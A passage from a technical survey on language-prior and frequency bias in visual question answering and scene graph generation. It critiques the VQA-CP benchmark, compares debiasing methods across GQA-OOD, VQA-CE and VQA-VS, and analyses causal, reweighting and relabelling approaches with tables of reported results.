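About 56% of the VQA-CP v2 test questions are "other" questions, whose answers are not yes, no or a number. They have too many candidate answers for guessing to work, and the inverted random method scores 0.02% on them. Debiasing also helps far less here. In the table, UpDn scores 43.95% on these questions, and CF-VQA and the random-image method score between 44% and 46%. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend analysing "other" questions alone, and consider it acceptable to train on them alone, which roughly halves the training time.

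They did this for their own baseline and for three published methods. The random-image penalty worked best at λ = 4, a much weaker setting than the one that maximised overall accuracy. It raised UpDn's accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% on the test set but lowered it from 59.14% to 56.89% on held-out questions. "Unshuffling", which divides the training data into groups with different statistics, gained the most on the test set, from 43.33% to 48.06%, and lost less than a point on held-out questions. Another method, which trains on pairs of contrasting examples, gained about 1.4 points on both sets. Guessing cannot explain these small improvements.

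Teney and colleagues also point out that a simple classifier can tell from a question which kind of answer it needs more than 99% of the time. A researcher could therefore answer yes/no and number questions by inverted guessing and send the rest to an ordinary model. Using UpDn trained on "other" questions, and the mix of question types in the test set, this would score about

0.29 × 83.25 + 0.15 × 49.30 + 0.56 × 45.96 ≈ 57%

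which is 2 points above CF-VQA's best result, although no part of the system has learned to rely more on images.

### Gains from irrelevant visual cues

Some methods try to remove the language prior by training a model to rely on the image regions that people find important. HINT ranks regions by how strongly each influences the score of the correct answer, and penalises the model when that ranking differs from the one derived from maps of human attention. SCR uses people's written explanations to pick out important regions, and penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one. Both raise UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points.

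Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether it matters which regions a model is trained to look at. In some runs they replaced each region's human importance score s with 1 − s, so that the model learned to look at the wrong regions, and in others they used random scores. Ordinary UpDn scored 40.1% in their experiments.

| Importance scores used in training | HINT | SCR |
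|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the four versions of each method are not statistically significant. On about 90% of test questions, the version with human scores and each of the other versions were either both right or both wrong. All versions fitted the training data worse than UpDn, which had a training accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the model forget the training prior.

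They confirmed this with a method that uses no visual cues. It adds a loss that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, whether or not it is correct. The method reached 48.5% accuracy when the loss was applied to a random 1% of the examples, redrawn every epoch, and 48.9% when it was applied to a fixed 1%. A likely reason is that the loss lowers each answer's score in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so the scores of answers favoured by the prior fall most.

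Human cues did improve where the models looked, but the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends this line of work on the grounds that the data is flawed. Object detectors often miss the thing a question asks about, so researchers train and test on questions that no model could answer by looking in the right place. Matching objects to questions by their position in the image makes this worse. In GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, it marks 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the matching uses their meaning. Better data may show that visual cues help, but random cues can still match the gains that HINT and SCR reported on VQA-CP.

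### Three tests without reversed answers

Several groups responded by building tests that keep the natural training data and evaluate models on examples where a shortcut fails. A method then cannot rely on an artificial reversal of the answer distribution, and researchers can measure the in-domain and out-of-distribution accuracy of the same model.

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD. GQA's questions are generated from annotated scene graphs, so each belongs to a narrow group, such as questions about the colour of a rose. Kervadec and colleagues kept the groups with the most uneven answer distributions and divided each group's answers into a head of common ones and a tail of rare ones. An answer belongs to the tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For a rose,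 "red" would be in the head and "blue" in the tail. GQA-OOD has a shifted validation set as well as a shifted test set, so researchers don't need to tune on the test set.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues introduced VQA-CE in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021), and it also covers shortcuts that use the image. They searched the VQA v2 training set for rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects in the picture. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the training examples it fits, but it fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the field is for soccer. The search found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects. VQA-CE measures accuracy on the 63,298 validation questions that every matching rule gets wrong.

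*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, which has nine shifted test sets, each for one kind of shortcut, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the image or a combination of these. Each test set contains the rare answers within groups whose answers are unevenly distributed, much as in GQA-OOD. Si and colleagues chose models only on validation data that share the training statistics, since nobody knows the shift in advance in real use.

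The table shows how many points each method gained or lost relative to the model it was added to, with a range where published comparisons differ. The learned-mixin row covers versions with and without the entropy penalty. The CF-VQA row uses UpDn and, in each study, the version that scored higher on VQA-CP v2.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD, tail | VQA-CE, counterexamples | VQA-VS, mean of nine |
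|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +1.5 to +10.9 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Learned-mixin | +9.0 to +13.2 | −9.9 to −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| CF-VQA | +13.6 to +16.0 | −1.5 | – | – |

The gains on VQA-CP nearly vanish or become losses on other datasets. In the survey's experiments with UpDn, CF-VQA lowered accuracy on GQA-OOD from 42.62% to 41.11% on the tail and from 50.89% to 47.78% on the head. A variant of CF-VQA in the same experiments raised tail accuracy to 44.21% but did not improve UpDn on VQA-CP v2. *Adaptive loose optimization for robust question answering* (2023), however, reports that neither version improves head or tail accuracy on the GQA-OOD test set. RUBi's gain on VQA-CP also depends on the model it is added to, at about 9 to 11 points with S-MRL but only 1.5 to 4.5 with UpDn.

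The larger losses for RUBi and learned-mixin come from Kervadec and colleagues and depend on the implementation. *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering*, a later paper, reports a 1.2-point gain on the tail for RUBi and a 1.4-point loss for learned-mixin. The GQA-OOD test tail has only 1,063 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so differences of this size are weak evidence of a real effect. Still, no study in the table shows a clear gain for any of the three methods.

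These failures are stronger evidence than they seem, because a model can also raise its tail accuracy by avoiding common answers. Kervadec and colleagues varied how rare an answer had to be to count as tail, and found that debiasing lowered accuracy on frequent answers and left it almost unchanged on the rarest ones. Keeping RUBi's question-only branch at test time raised tail accuracy from 35.7% back to 42.1%, the same as without RUBi, so removing the prior had not helped even where the prior was misleading.

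VQA-CE is a less direct test of these methods because a question-only branch cannot learn the shortcut from a racket in the image to "tennis", and because models tested on it train on VQA v2, which has a weaker language prior than VQA-CP. The closest equivalent to VQA-CP is the VQA-VS test set based on question types. On that set, learned-mixin gained 0.9 points and RUBi lost 5.5. Learned-mixin also lost 8.3 points on ordinary test data.

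VQA-VS also shows that a method's gain can depend on which data researchers use to select models. Si and colleagues tested SSL, which adds training questions paired with unrelated images. It beat UpDn by 0.24 points on average when they selected models on the shifted test sets, but fell 1.18 points below it when they selected on ordinary validation data.

Pretraining on large collections of images and text improves accuracy on all of these tests. LXMERT, which was pretrained but not debiased, beat UpDn by 7.7 points on the GQA-OOD tail and by 6.9 on the VQA-VS average, and also did better on ordinary test data. Another pretrained model, ViLBERT, gained 5.3 points on the VQA-CE counterexamples. The prior still matters for such models, however. The survey lists LXMERT at 73.06% on VQA v2 but 51.78% on VQA-CP v2.

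### Replies from the defenders

Some later methods do better on the harder questions. *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) argues that its model uses the image and does not merely rely on inverse language bias, because adding an "inverse supervision" step brings no further improvement. This is weak evidence, since a method that already made full use of the reversal would give the same result. The model's 49.59% accuracy on "other" questions in VQA-CP v2 is better evidence, as it is 4.5 points above the published UpDn baseline used for comparison. The paper acknowledges that the model loses accuracy on VQA v2 and may overestimate the bias in some examples.

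GenB, from *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022), trains a bias-only model that receives the question and random noise instead of an image, and learns to imitate the main model. With UpDn it reached 59.15% on VQA-CP v2. Unlike the earlier methods, it also improved on GQA-OOD, by 3.5 points on the tail and 2.6 on the head. On VQA-CE, however, it gained only 0.9 points on the counterexamples, while its accuracy on the full VQA v2 validation set fell from 63.52% to 57.87%. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), whose method trains on edited examples and re-ranks the answers, also reports gains on GQA-OOD. Debiasing can therefore help on natural shifts, but the gains are much smaller than on VQA-CP and do not carry over to every test.

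Introspective distillation, the reply from CF-VQA's first author, recovers some in-domain accuracy. It does not address the reversal, because the student learns partly from the over-corrected predictions.

VQA-CP is still used despite the criticism. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes it as the main benchmark for studying bias in VQA models. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a gain of 20.95 points over UpDn on VQA-CP v2 and uses VQA v2 as its in-domain test. Its model scores only about half a point higher than its teacher model on VQA-CP v2.

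*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) instead measures how much nine recent vision-language models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, rely on the language prior. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input according to their average contribution. The test data include images that contradict common sense, yes/no questions from VQA v2, and questions about whether an object is present. The measure applies to each answer separately, so it does not require test data with reversed answer frequencies.

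## Subtracting context in scene graph generation

A network that labels the relation between two objects in a photograph can use the objects' appearance, their names and their surroundings. Tang and colleagues treat appearance as the evidence and the rest as context. At test time they subtract the prediction the network makes using only the context, much as CF-VQA subtracts the prediction made using only the question.

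### From photograph to relation scores

Besides detecting objects and labelling the links between them, most scene graph systems refine the features of both with information from the rest of the image, as Agarwal, Mangal and Vipul describe in *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020). Tang and colleagues rebuilt three such networks in one codebase: MOTIFS, which is the network of Zellers and colleagues, VCTree and VTransE. All three work as follows:

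1. Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, draws the boxes and proposes a name for each object. Tang and colleagues train it first and then freeze it, so training on relations cannot change it.
2. The network computes a feature vector for each object from the pixels in its box, the position of the box and the proposed name. MOTIFS and VCTree also mix in information about the other objects, which MOTIFS reads as a sequence and VCTree arranges in a tree.
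3. The network decides on a final name for each object from its feature vector.
4. For each pair of objects, the network also extracts features from the union region, the box that covers both objects. These features describe the surroundings.

Three branches then score every relation for the pair. The feature branch merges the two objects' feature vectors, and the surroundings branch uses the union region. The names branch is in effect a table of learned scores, one for each relation and ordered pair of names. With 150 names there are 22,500 such pairs, so this branch can store the frequency prior directly.

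Tang and colleagues test two ways to combine the branches. With F, S and N for the scores from features, surroundings and names, R for another score computed from the features, and σ for the sigmoid, they are:

SUM: y = F + S + N

GATE: y = R · σ(F + S + N)

The training loss is cross-entropy on the object names and on the relations. Tang and colleagues add auxiliary losses that train each branch to predict the relation by itself, to keep any one branch, especially the names branch, from dominating the result. As a side effect, the feature branch also learns that "on" is usually right, because it has to predict the same skewed labels alone.

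### The second run

At test time the network scores each pair of objects twice, first in the ordinary way. For the second run, Tang and colleagues replace the features of the two objects with the average feature over the training set, but keep the names and surroundings from the first run. They subtract the second set of scores from the first and use the result in place of the ordinary scores. The method adds no parameters and requires no retraining. A vector of zeros can also replace the features, but the average worked slightly better.

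The table below works through the dog on the surfboard with SUM fusion. The numbers are invented.

| Relation | Features | Surroundings | Names | First run | Features of an average pair | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| standing on | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| sitting on | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

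The ordinary network scores "on" highest by a wide margin. But an average pair of objects would get the same score for "on", so the score doesn't come from anything specific to this dog. The dog's straight legs raise the score for "standing on" 2.5 points above an average pair's, so subtracting the average pair's scores ranks "standing on" first.

The feature branch alone would still predict "on", by 2.0 to 1.5. Removing the context is therefore not enough in this example, but subtracting the average pair's scores changes the prediction. Measurements on MOTIFS are consistent with this. With the correct objects given, mean recall@100 is 15.8% for the whole network, 17.6% for the feature branch alone and 29.1% for the subtracted scores. Subtracting the average pair thus accounts for about 11.5 of the 13.3 points gained.

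In VTransE with SUM fusion, the average pair gets the same scores in every image, so the method is equivalent to the feature branch plus a fixed offset for each relation. In MOTIFS, the object names also enter the feature branch, so the offsets can vary with the names.

Tang and colleagues hold the names fixed because they want to remove the bias attached to this particular pair. If the average features could also change the names, the second run would use the names score of an average pair, N̄, and the difference would be

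(F + S + N) − (F̄ + S + N̄) = (F − F̄) + (N − N̄)

The last term is how much more strongly the names "dog" and "surfboard" suggest a relation than average names do. If N̄ is 1.5 for "on", the score for "on" keeps 1.0 point unrelated to how the dog looks. Fixing the names removes this term. Whether the names were fixed or changed hardly affected mean recall@100 on MOTIFS, which was 29.0% with changing names.

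### Good bias and bad bias

Tang and colleagues want to keep some priors. They list three reasons why relation labels are skewed. First, some of the skew reflects the world, since more people than dogs carry bags. Second, annotators find "beside" easier to choose than "eating on" for a person at a table. Third, annotators tend to write "on" for a person who is riding a bike.

Some of the bias a network learns from such data is useful. People read books and do not eat them, for example, so a good prior rules out most candidate relations before the network analyzes the image in detail. The bad bias is the dominance of vague labels such as "on" and "near" over precise ones such as "standing on" and "behind". Tang and colleagues argue that reweighting or resampling the training data destroys the useful bias along with the bad. They therefore let the network learn the prior from the original data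 and subtract the bad bias afterwards.

The fusion method determines whether the good bias survives. Suppose a person holds an open book close to their mouth. The features give "reading" and "eating" a score of 2.0 each, while those of an average pair give "reading" 0.5 and "eating" 0.1. With SUM fusion, the subtraction cancels the scores from the object names, however strongly they count against eating a book. This leaves 1.5 for "reading" and 1.9 for "eating", so the network predicts "eating".

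With GATE fusion, the names can close the gate. Suppose the gate is 0.95 for "reading" and 0.02 for "eating" in the first run, and 0.73 and almost 0 in the second. The differences are then

reading: 2.0 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.73 = 1.54

eating: 2.0 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.04

and "reading" wins easily. GATE can therefore keep the useful prior, while SUM keeps only what the feature branch has absorbed. Tang and colleagues report an error of the kind one would expect when context drops out. The subtracted scores overemphasise actions, so the network labels a sign on a pole "holding", where the plain network's "on" is more natural. In other cases the subtraction corrects the plain network. For a girl who is not touching a kite, the plain network answered "holding", and the subtracted scores gave "looking at".

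### Gains over the same network without subtraction

Tang and colleagues compare each network with itself, changing only how it scores relations at test time. Besides mean recall and zero-shot recall, they introduced an image retrieval test that uses captions as queries. A parser turns an image's captions into a graph of objects and relations, and a small matching network, trained on 35,859 images, compares that graph with the detected scene graphs. The matching network does not use pixels, so labeling both walkers and bystanders "person on street" makes their images harder to tell apart.

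The table gives percentages without and with subtraction. "Given" means the system receives the correct boxes and names, and "from scratch" means it has only the image. The last column is the percentage of searches that rank the right image in the top 100 of 1,000. Random ranking would do this 10% of the time.

| Network and fusion | Mean recall@100, given | Mean recall@100, from scratch | Zero-shot recall@100, given | Images found from captions |
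|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIFS, SUM | 15.8 → 29.1 | 6.8 → 9.8 | 14.5 → 18.2 | 39.9 → 53.6 |
| MOTIFS, GATE | 16.8 → 28.3 | 8.5 → 9.9 | 10.6 → 11.0 | 45.6 → 59.2 |
| VTransE, SUM | 15.8 → 28.0 | 6.0 → 10.5 | 14.7 → 17.6 | 42.3 → 48.4 |
| VTransE, GATE | 18.6 → 28.4 | 8.0 → 10.2 | 5.9 → 7.9 | 41.8 → 50.4 |
| VCTree, SUM | 16.1 → 28.7 | 6.9 → 11.1 | 14.3 → 17.6 | 37.4 → 57.0 |
| VCTree, GATE | 16.6 → 26.6 | 7.7 → 10.3 | 6.8 → 8.1 | 44.1 → 55.5 |

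Subtracting context gives better results in all 24 comparisons, which cover three networks and two fusion methods. Mean recall rises by 10 to 13 points when the objects are given. It rises by only 1.4 to 4.5 points when the system must find and name the objects itself, because a system that misses or misnames an object cannot label its relations correctly. Recall for some relations rises from zero, and Tang and colleagues note that networks with good ordinary recall had a recall@100 of 0.0 for "parked on" and "laying on".

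Zero-shot recall is a more direct test of whether the network uses the image. Subtracting context raises it by about 3 to 4 points with SUM fusion but only 0.4 to 2 points with GATE. The SUM networks also have higher zero-shot recall before the subtraction. Both differences may arise because GATE fusion can keep the prior based on object names, which lowers the scores of combinations the network has never seen.

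Another strength of the caption test is that the network names the same objects with and without subtraction, so the improvement has to come from the relations. For MOTIFS with SUM fusion, subtraction improved the median rank of the right image from 155 to 91 among 1,000 images and from 708 to 425 among 5,000. But relations that vary more from image to image would help the matching network even if some were wrong.

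Tang and colleagues also argue that the method does not merely shift predictions towards rare labels, as the fall in ordinary recall might suggest. They point out that recall improved for "behind" and "above", which are among the ten most frequent relations but more precise than "near".

### Successors that also argue causally

Most later causal methods for scene graphs drop the second run. Two of the papers below object to the extra computation, and one calls it unbearable, although only the relation scorer has to run again, not the detector.

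Sun, Zhi and colleagues (2023) present TsCM in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation via Two-stage Causal Modeling*. In their causal graph, two confounders affect both the image and the relation. These are the skewed distribution of labels and "semantic confusion", the difficulty of telling apart similar relations such as "carrying" and "holding". TsCM deals with the confusion during training and the skew afterwards.

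The training stage finds the five relations most similar to each relation, judging only by the relative position and size of the two boxes. For an example with correct relation y and logits f, the loss is

L = log [ 1 + Σ_similar (π_k / π_y) · exp(f_k − f_y) + Σ_other exp(f_k − f_y) ]

where k runs over the wrong relations and π is a relation's frequency in the training data. The factor π_k / π_y has the same effect as adding log π to each logit, so this is the logit-adjusted loss described earlier, restricted to the similar relations. If "on" is 100 times as common as "standing on", the loss for a dog standing on a surfboard treats the logit of "on" as 4.6 higher than it is. The network therefore has to raise "standing on" much further to beat it.

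The second stage multiplies the exponentiated logits of the three highest-ranked relations by learned factors, one for each relation at each rank. This is the same as adding an offset to each logit. Sun, Zhi and colleagues choose the factors that give the most correct predictions on training cases, half of which are already right and half of which need fixing. Three ranks are enough for most errors, because when MOTIFS is wrong, the correct relation is second in 72.5% of cases and third in 16.3%.

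TsCM raised the mean recall@100 of MOTIFS with given objects from 16.8% to 40.9%. The training stage alone reached 20.1% and the offsets alone 33.3%, so most of the gain comes from correcting the logits after training. Ordinary logit adjustment built into the training loss, which uses label frequencies and no causal graph, reached 35.3% in the same comparison, 5.6 points below TsCM. It reached only 16.7% when applied at test time.

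Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Adjustment Module for Debiasing Scene Graph Generation*, treat the label statistics themselves as causal variables. How common two objects are affects how often they occur together, which affects how often they form a pair, and the pairs in turn determine which relations are common. A small transformer network takes these four sets of frequencies as input and returns one factor for each triplet, which multiplies the logit:

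score = f(relation) × a(first name, relation, second name)

The factor uses only the object names from the image. It corrects a frequency prior that differs between object pairs, which a single factor per relation cannot do. For example, "on" accounts for 34.8% of all relations, but "bag, on, arm" accounts for only 0.037% of training examples. MOTIFS nearly always classifies "window, on, building" correctly and "woman, on, horse" incorrectly.

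Liu and colleagues also infer new pairs by analogy, to cover triplets absent from the training data. If the data contains "girl, sitting on, chair", and "girl" and "boy" have similar word vectors, the module treats a boy and a chair as a plausible pair too.

With given objects, the module raised the mean recall@100 of MOTIFS from 16.8% to 39.3% and its zero-shot recall@100 from 9.4% to 20.3%. Without the inferred pairs, these rose only to 34.5% and 13.5%, so the analogies account for most of the zero-shot gain. The 9.4% starting point is lower than the zero-shot recall of either MOTIFS baseline of Tang and colleagues, which makes the gain look larger compared with theirs, but the final 20.3% is still higher than their 18.2%.

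The causal derivation does not fully explain these gains. Liu and colleagues train the module with ordinary cross-entropy, which by itself rewards a model for keeping the prior. They also report that plain logit adjustment has almost no effect on scene graphs, but the version they tested multiplies logits by inverse label frequencies. Menon and colleagues' objection to rescaling logits applies to that version, so this result is not evidence against the additive rule.

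*A Reverse Causal Framework to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RcSGG, which changes the examples the relation classifier sees during training. The usual causal chain runs from the image to the relation features to the predicted label. RcSGG reverses the second arrow, so that the results of training determine the features. It keeps a pool of relation features from the whole training set. After each batch, it uses the loss on each relation to decide how many extra examples of that relation to add to the next batch, giving priority to examples with different pairs of object names. It also discards pairs without an annotated relation until the rest make up a fixed proportion. At test time the network runs once, as usual.

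The reversed graph is hard to accept as it stands. It makes the relation features a common effect of image and label, although Sun, Liu and colleagues call them a confounder. It also makes image and label independent, which, taken literally, would mean the image carries no information about the label. They explain that they mean only that one relation in an image should not influence the prediction of another. Their supporting theorem requires roughly equal numbers of each relation in a batch, so the procedure can be understood without the graph, as a form of balancing. The procedure raised the mean recall@100 of MOTIFS from 16.8% to 41.4% when the objects were given.

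They name DSDI as the closest earlier method. It separates whether two objects are related from how they are related, and gives rare relations more weight in the loss. Its mean recall@100 is 35.5% when the objects are given. *CAGE-SGG* (2026) also applies counterfactual methods to open-vocabulary scene graphs, whose relation labels need not come from a fixed list.

The table compares the methods on MOTIFS by mean recall@100, in percent.

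| Method | What changes | Scoring runs at test time | Given objects | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, SUM | Scores at test time | 2 | 15.8 → 29.1 | 6.8 → 9.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, TsCM | Training loss, then offsets for the top three relations | 1 | 16.8 → 40.9 | 8.5 → 19.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | One learned factor per triplet | 1 | 16.8 → 39.3 | 8.5 → 18.2 |
| Sun and colleagues, RcSGG | Choice of training examples | 1 | 16.8 → 41.4 | 8.5 → 19.9 |

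The successors' baseline values, 16.8% with given objects and 8.5% from scratch, come from the GATE version of MOTIFS, on which subtraction reached 28.3% and 9.9%. The successors therefore beat subtraction by 11 to 13 points in the first setting and 8 to 10 points in the second. However, the ordinary recall that TsCM and the adjustment module report for their baseline matches the SUM version, so their "MOTIFS" baseline combines results from two different networks.

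## What the gains in scene graph generation consist of

Subtracting context nearly doubled the mean recall of MOTIFS when the system received the correct objects. The gain could come from the network using information about the two objects better once their context is removed. It could also come from lowering the scores of common relations for all object pairs, as logit adjustment does with one fixed offset per relation.

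### One offset for everything, or one for each pair

Tang and colleagues separated the two with a control, the total effect, which lets the object names change in the second run and so removes little more than one constant per relation. Their own method, the total direct effect, keeps the names fixed. The table gives results in percent for MOTIFS with SUM fusion. "Boxes" means that the system received the objects' boxes but had to name the objects itself.

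| Version of MOTIFS | Mean recall@100: given objects | Boxes | From scratch | Zero-shot recall@100: given objects | Boxes | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.8 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Feature branch alone | 17.6 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 17.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Reweighting | 21.9 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Resampling | 20.0 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Total effect | 29.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
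| Total direct effect | 29.1 | 14.9 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

When the objects are given, the total effect accounts for 13.2 of the 13.3 points that the subtraction adds to mean recall. When the scene graph is generated from scratch, it accounts for 2.8 of 3.0 points. On this measure, nearly all of the improvement comes from removing a general frequency prior, and very little comes from removing the bias tied to a particular pair, such as a dog and a surfboard.

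Other measures favour the pair-specific version, the total direct effect. When the network has to name the objects in given boxes, the total direct effect finds 4.5% of unseen triplets, while the total effect finds 2.0%, fewer than the plain network. In the search for images by caption, the total effect put the right image in the top 100 for 49.9% of searches, 3.7 points below the total direct effect. But the two tie on unseen triplets when the object names are given. If the prior attached to the names were holding unseen triplets back, a gap should appear there too, so the gap in the naming task probably has to do with how naming errors affect the relation scores.

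The feature branch alone reaches 17.6% on unseen triplets when the objects are given and 2.7% from scratch, close to the full method. Most of the zero-shot gain therefore comes from leaving out the context, unlike the gain in mean recall.

### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the inverse of its label's frequency, and resampling shows the network rare relations more often. When the network must detect the objects itself, both methods match the subtraction on mean recall and, like the plain network, find almost no triplets unseen in training. When the objects are given, reweighting lowers zero-shot recall from 14.5% to 0.9%. This drop fits Tang and colleagues' argument that such methods destroy the useful prior, but resampling leaves zero-shot recall about the same.

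The reweighting baseline's results also vary between papers. For MOTIFS with given objects, Tang and colleagues report a mean recall@100 of 21.9%. Chiou, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Recovering the Unbiased Scene Graphs from the Biased Ones*, got 18.6% from their own implementation, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Unbiased Scene Graph Generation*, got 34.5%. Subtraction scored between 27.9% and 29.1% in all three papers. It is thus the more reproducible method, but whether it beats reweighting depends on which reweighting result it is compared with.

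### What ordinary recall loses

Tang and colleagues left ordinary recall out of their main tables because it favours the most common relations. In later tests by Chiou and colleagues with given objects, the subtraction lowered the recall@100 of MOTIFS from 67.2% to 50.6% and its recall@20 from 59.0% to 32.9%. *Fine-Grained Scene Graph Generation with Data Transfer* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the model also had to detect the objects, recall fell from 35.1% to 20.3% while mean recall rose from 7.7% to 9.8%.

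Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to annotators' preference for vague labels. They found that what the plain network got right and the subtraction got "wrong" were mainly common relations that the subtraction had replaced with more specific ones. They also blame the subtraction's tendency to predict actions.

There is good evidence that the labels are poor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Labels*, report the same preference in Visual Genome, along with two other faults:

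- Annotators choose almost at random between synonyms. A man "has" a shirt in one place and is "with" a shirt in another, sometimes in the same image.
- They leave many true relations unlabelled, and training then treats those pairs as unrelated.

If vague labels explained the whole loss, the loss should shrink when a system may give several relations for the same pair, because "on" could then follow "standing on" in the ranking. The survey *Scene Graph Generation* (2022) recommends this unconstrained scoring for data with many synonyms and wrong labels. Chiou and colleagues used it to score MOTIFS with given objects. They grouped the 50 relations by frequency and averaged recall@100 over the relations in each group.

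| Relations | One label per pair: plain | With subtraction | Several labels per pair: plain | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 most frequent | 45.4 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 60.8 |
| 20 in the middle | 10.3 | 34.9 | 45.4 | 46.1 |
| 15 rarest | 0.0 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

With several labels allowed, the subtraction lowers recall on frequent relations by 18 points and does not raise it on the others. Overall mean recall falls from 44.7% to 38.2%. So the plain network often had the finer relation among its candidates already, and the subtraction pushed "on" down further than swapping first and second place would require. The test is imperfect because the system ranks its 100 predictions across all pairs in an image, and the subtraction also changes which pairs rank highest. Still, the result is evidence against vague labels as the full explanation for the loss, though the better caption search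 suggests that they explain part of it.

In the left half of the table, the 20 middle relations account for about 9.8 points of the 10.1-point gain in mean recall, and recall on the 15 rarest stays at zero. The subtraction can only bring out what the feature branch has learned, which is apparently very little for the rarest relations.

### Dividing by label frequencies

Several later methods correct frequencies or labels directly, without a causal graph. Chiou and colleagues start from the missing labels. Let y be the true relation of a pair x and s the label the annotators gave it, if any. For each relation r, the label frequency c_r is the share of true cases of r that annotators labelled. If they chose which cases to label at random, then

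P(s = r | x) = c_r · P(y = r | x)

A network trained on the labels estimates the left-hand side, so dividing by c_r recovers the probability of the relation itself. The method, called DLFE, estimates c_r during training:

1. In each batch, take the examples labelled r and average the probability that the network gives to r.
2. Mix this average into a running estimate, with a weight of 0.1 on the new value.
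3. At test time, divide the network's probability for each relation by the final estimate.

In an invented example, the network scores a car on a street 0.60 for "on" and 0.10 for "parked on", and the estimates are 0.75 and 0.05. Dividing each score by its estimate gives 0.8 and 2.0, and "parked on" now ranks first. A score of 2.0 cannot be a probability, so the theory fits only loosely. The estimate measures the network's confidence, which is low for rare relations partly because the network has seen few of them, and annotators do not choose what to label at random. In practice, DLFE is logit adjustment with these estimates in place of the label frequencies.

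When scene graphs are generated from scratch, an example counts towards the estimate only if the detector finds both objects and names them correctly. When the estimate was made after training, 9 of the 50 relations had no such example in the whole training set. Estimating during training yields examples for all 50, because it averages over many passes, with some images flipped.

### Showing the network different examples

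BGNN, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bipartite Graph Network with Adaptive Message Passing for Unbiased Scene Graph Generation*, combines a new relation network with resampling at two levels. Repeating an image that contains a rare relation also repeats all the "on" labels in it, so the method repeats images and then drops some of the common labels:

1. Give each relation with frequency f a repeat factor of √(0.07 / f), or 1 if that is larger.
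2. Repeat each image as often as its rarest relation requires.
3. In the repeated images, drop each label with probability 0.7 × (image's factor − relation's factor) / image's factor.

For a relation with a frequency of 0.07%, the factor is 10, so an image containing it appears ten times. Each "on" label in the image has a 63% chance of being dropped each time, so it appears 3.7 times on average. In the paper's ablation, combining the two steps raised BGNN's mean recall@100 for generating scene graphs from scratch from 9.7% to 12.6%, while ordinary recall fell slightly, from 36.1% to 35.8%. Repeating images without dropping labels gave 10.7% and 34.6%, respectively.

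### Changing the labels

IETrans, the method of Zhang, Yao and colleagues, rewrites the training data and trains a new network on the result. Its first part makes vague labels more specific:

1. Run a trained network on the training data. For each kind of triplet, such as "man, riding, bike", find the relations that it scores higher than the annotated one. "On" will usually be among them.
2. Check that the higher-scoring relation is the more general one. The test compares how much of each relation's data comes from this pair of objects. Men and bikes make up a large share of all "riding" examples and a tiny share of all "on" examples, so "on" is the general label.
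3. Take the "man, on, bike" examples, rank them by the network's score for "riding", and relabel the top 70% as "riding".

The second part labels object pairs that annotators skipped. For each such pair with overlapping boxes, it picks the highest-scoring relation among those that occur in training between the same kinds of object, excluding the 15 most frequent relations.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues show that some of the rewritten labels are unreasonable. In their tests, the tenth of the relabelled pairs that the network scored as least likely to be related at all improved the results most. They attribute this to the network classifying rare relations as no relation. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that extra examples of rare labels help whether or not each label is correct.

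NICE, the method in *The Devil is in the Labels*, treats an example as suspect if few others with the same label look like it, then replaces its label by a vote among similar examples. It changes the label for a girl on a chair from "in" to "sitting on".

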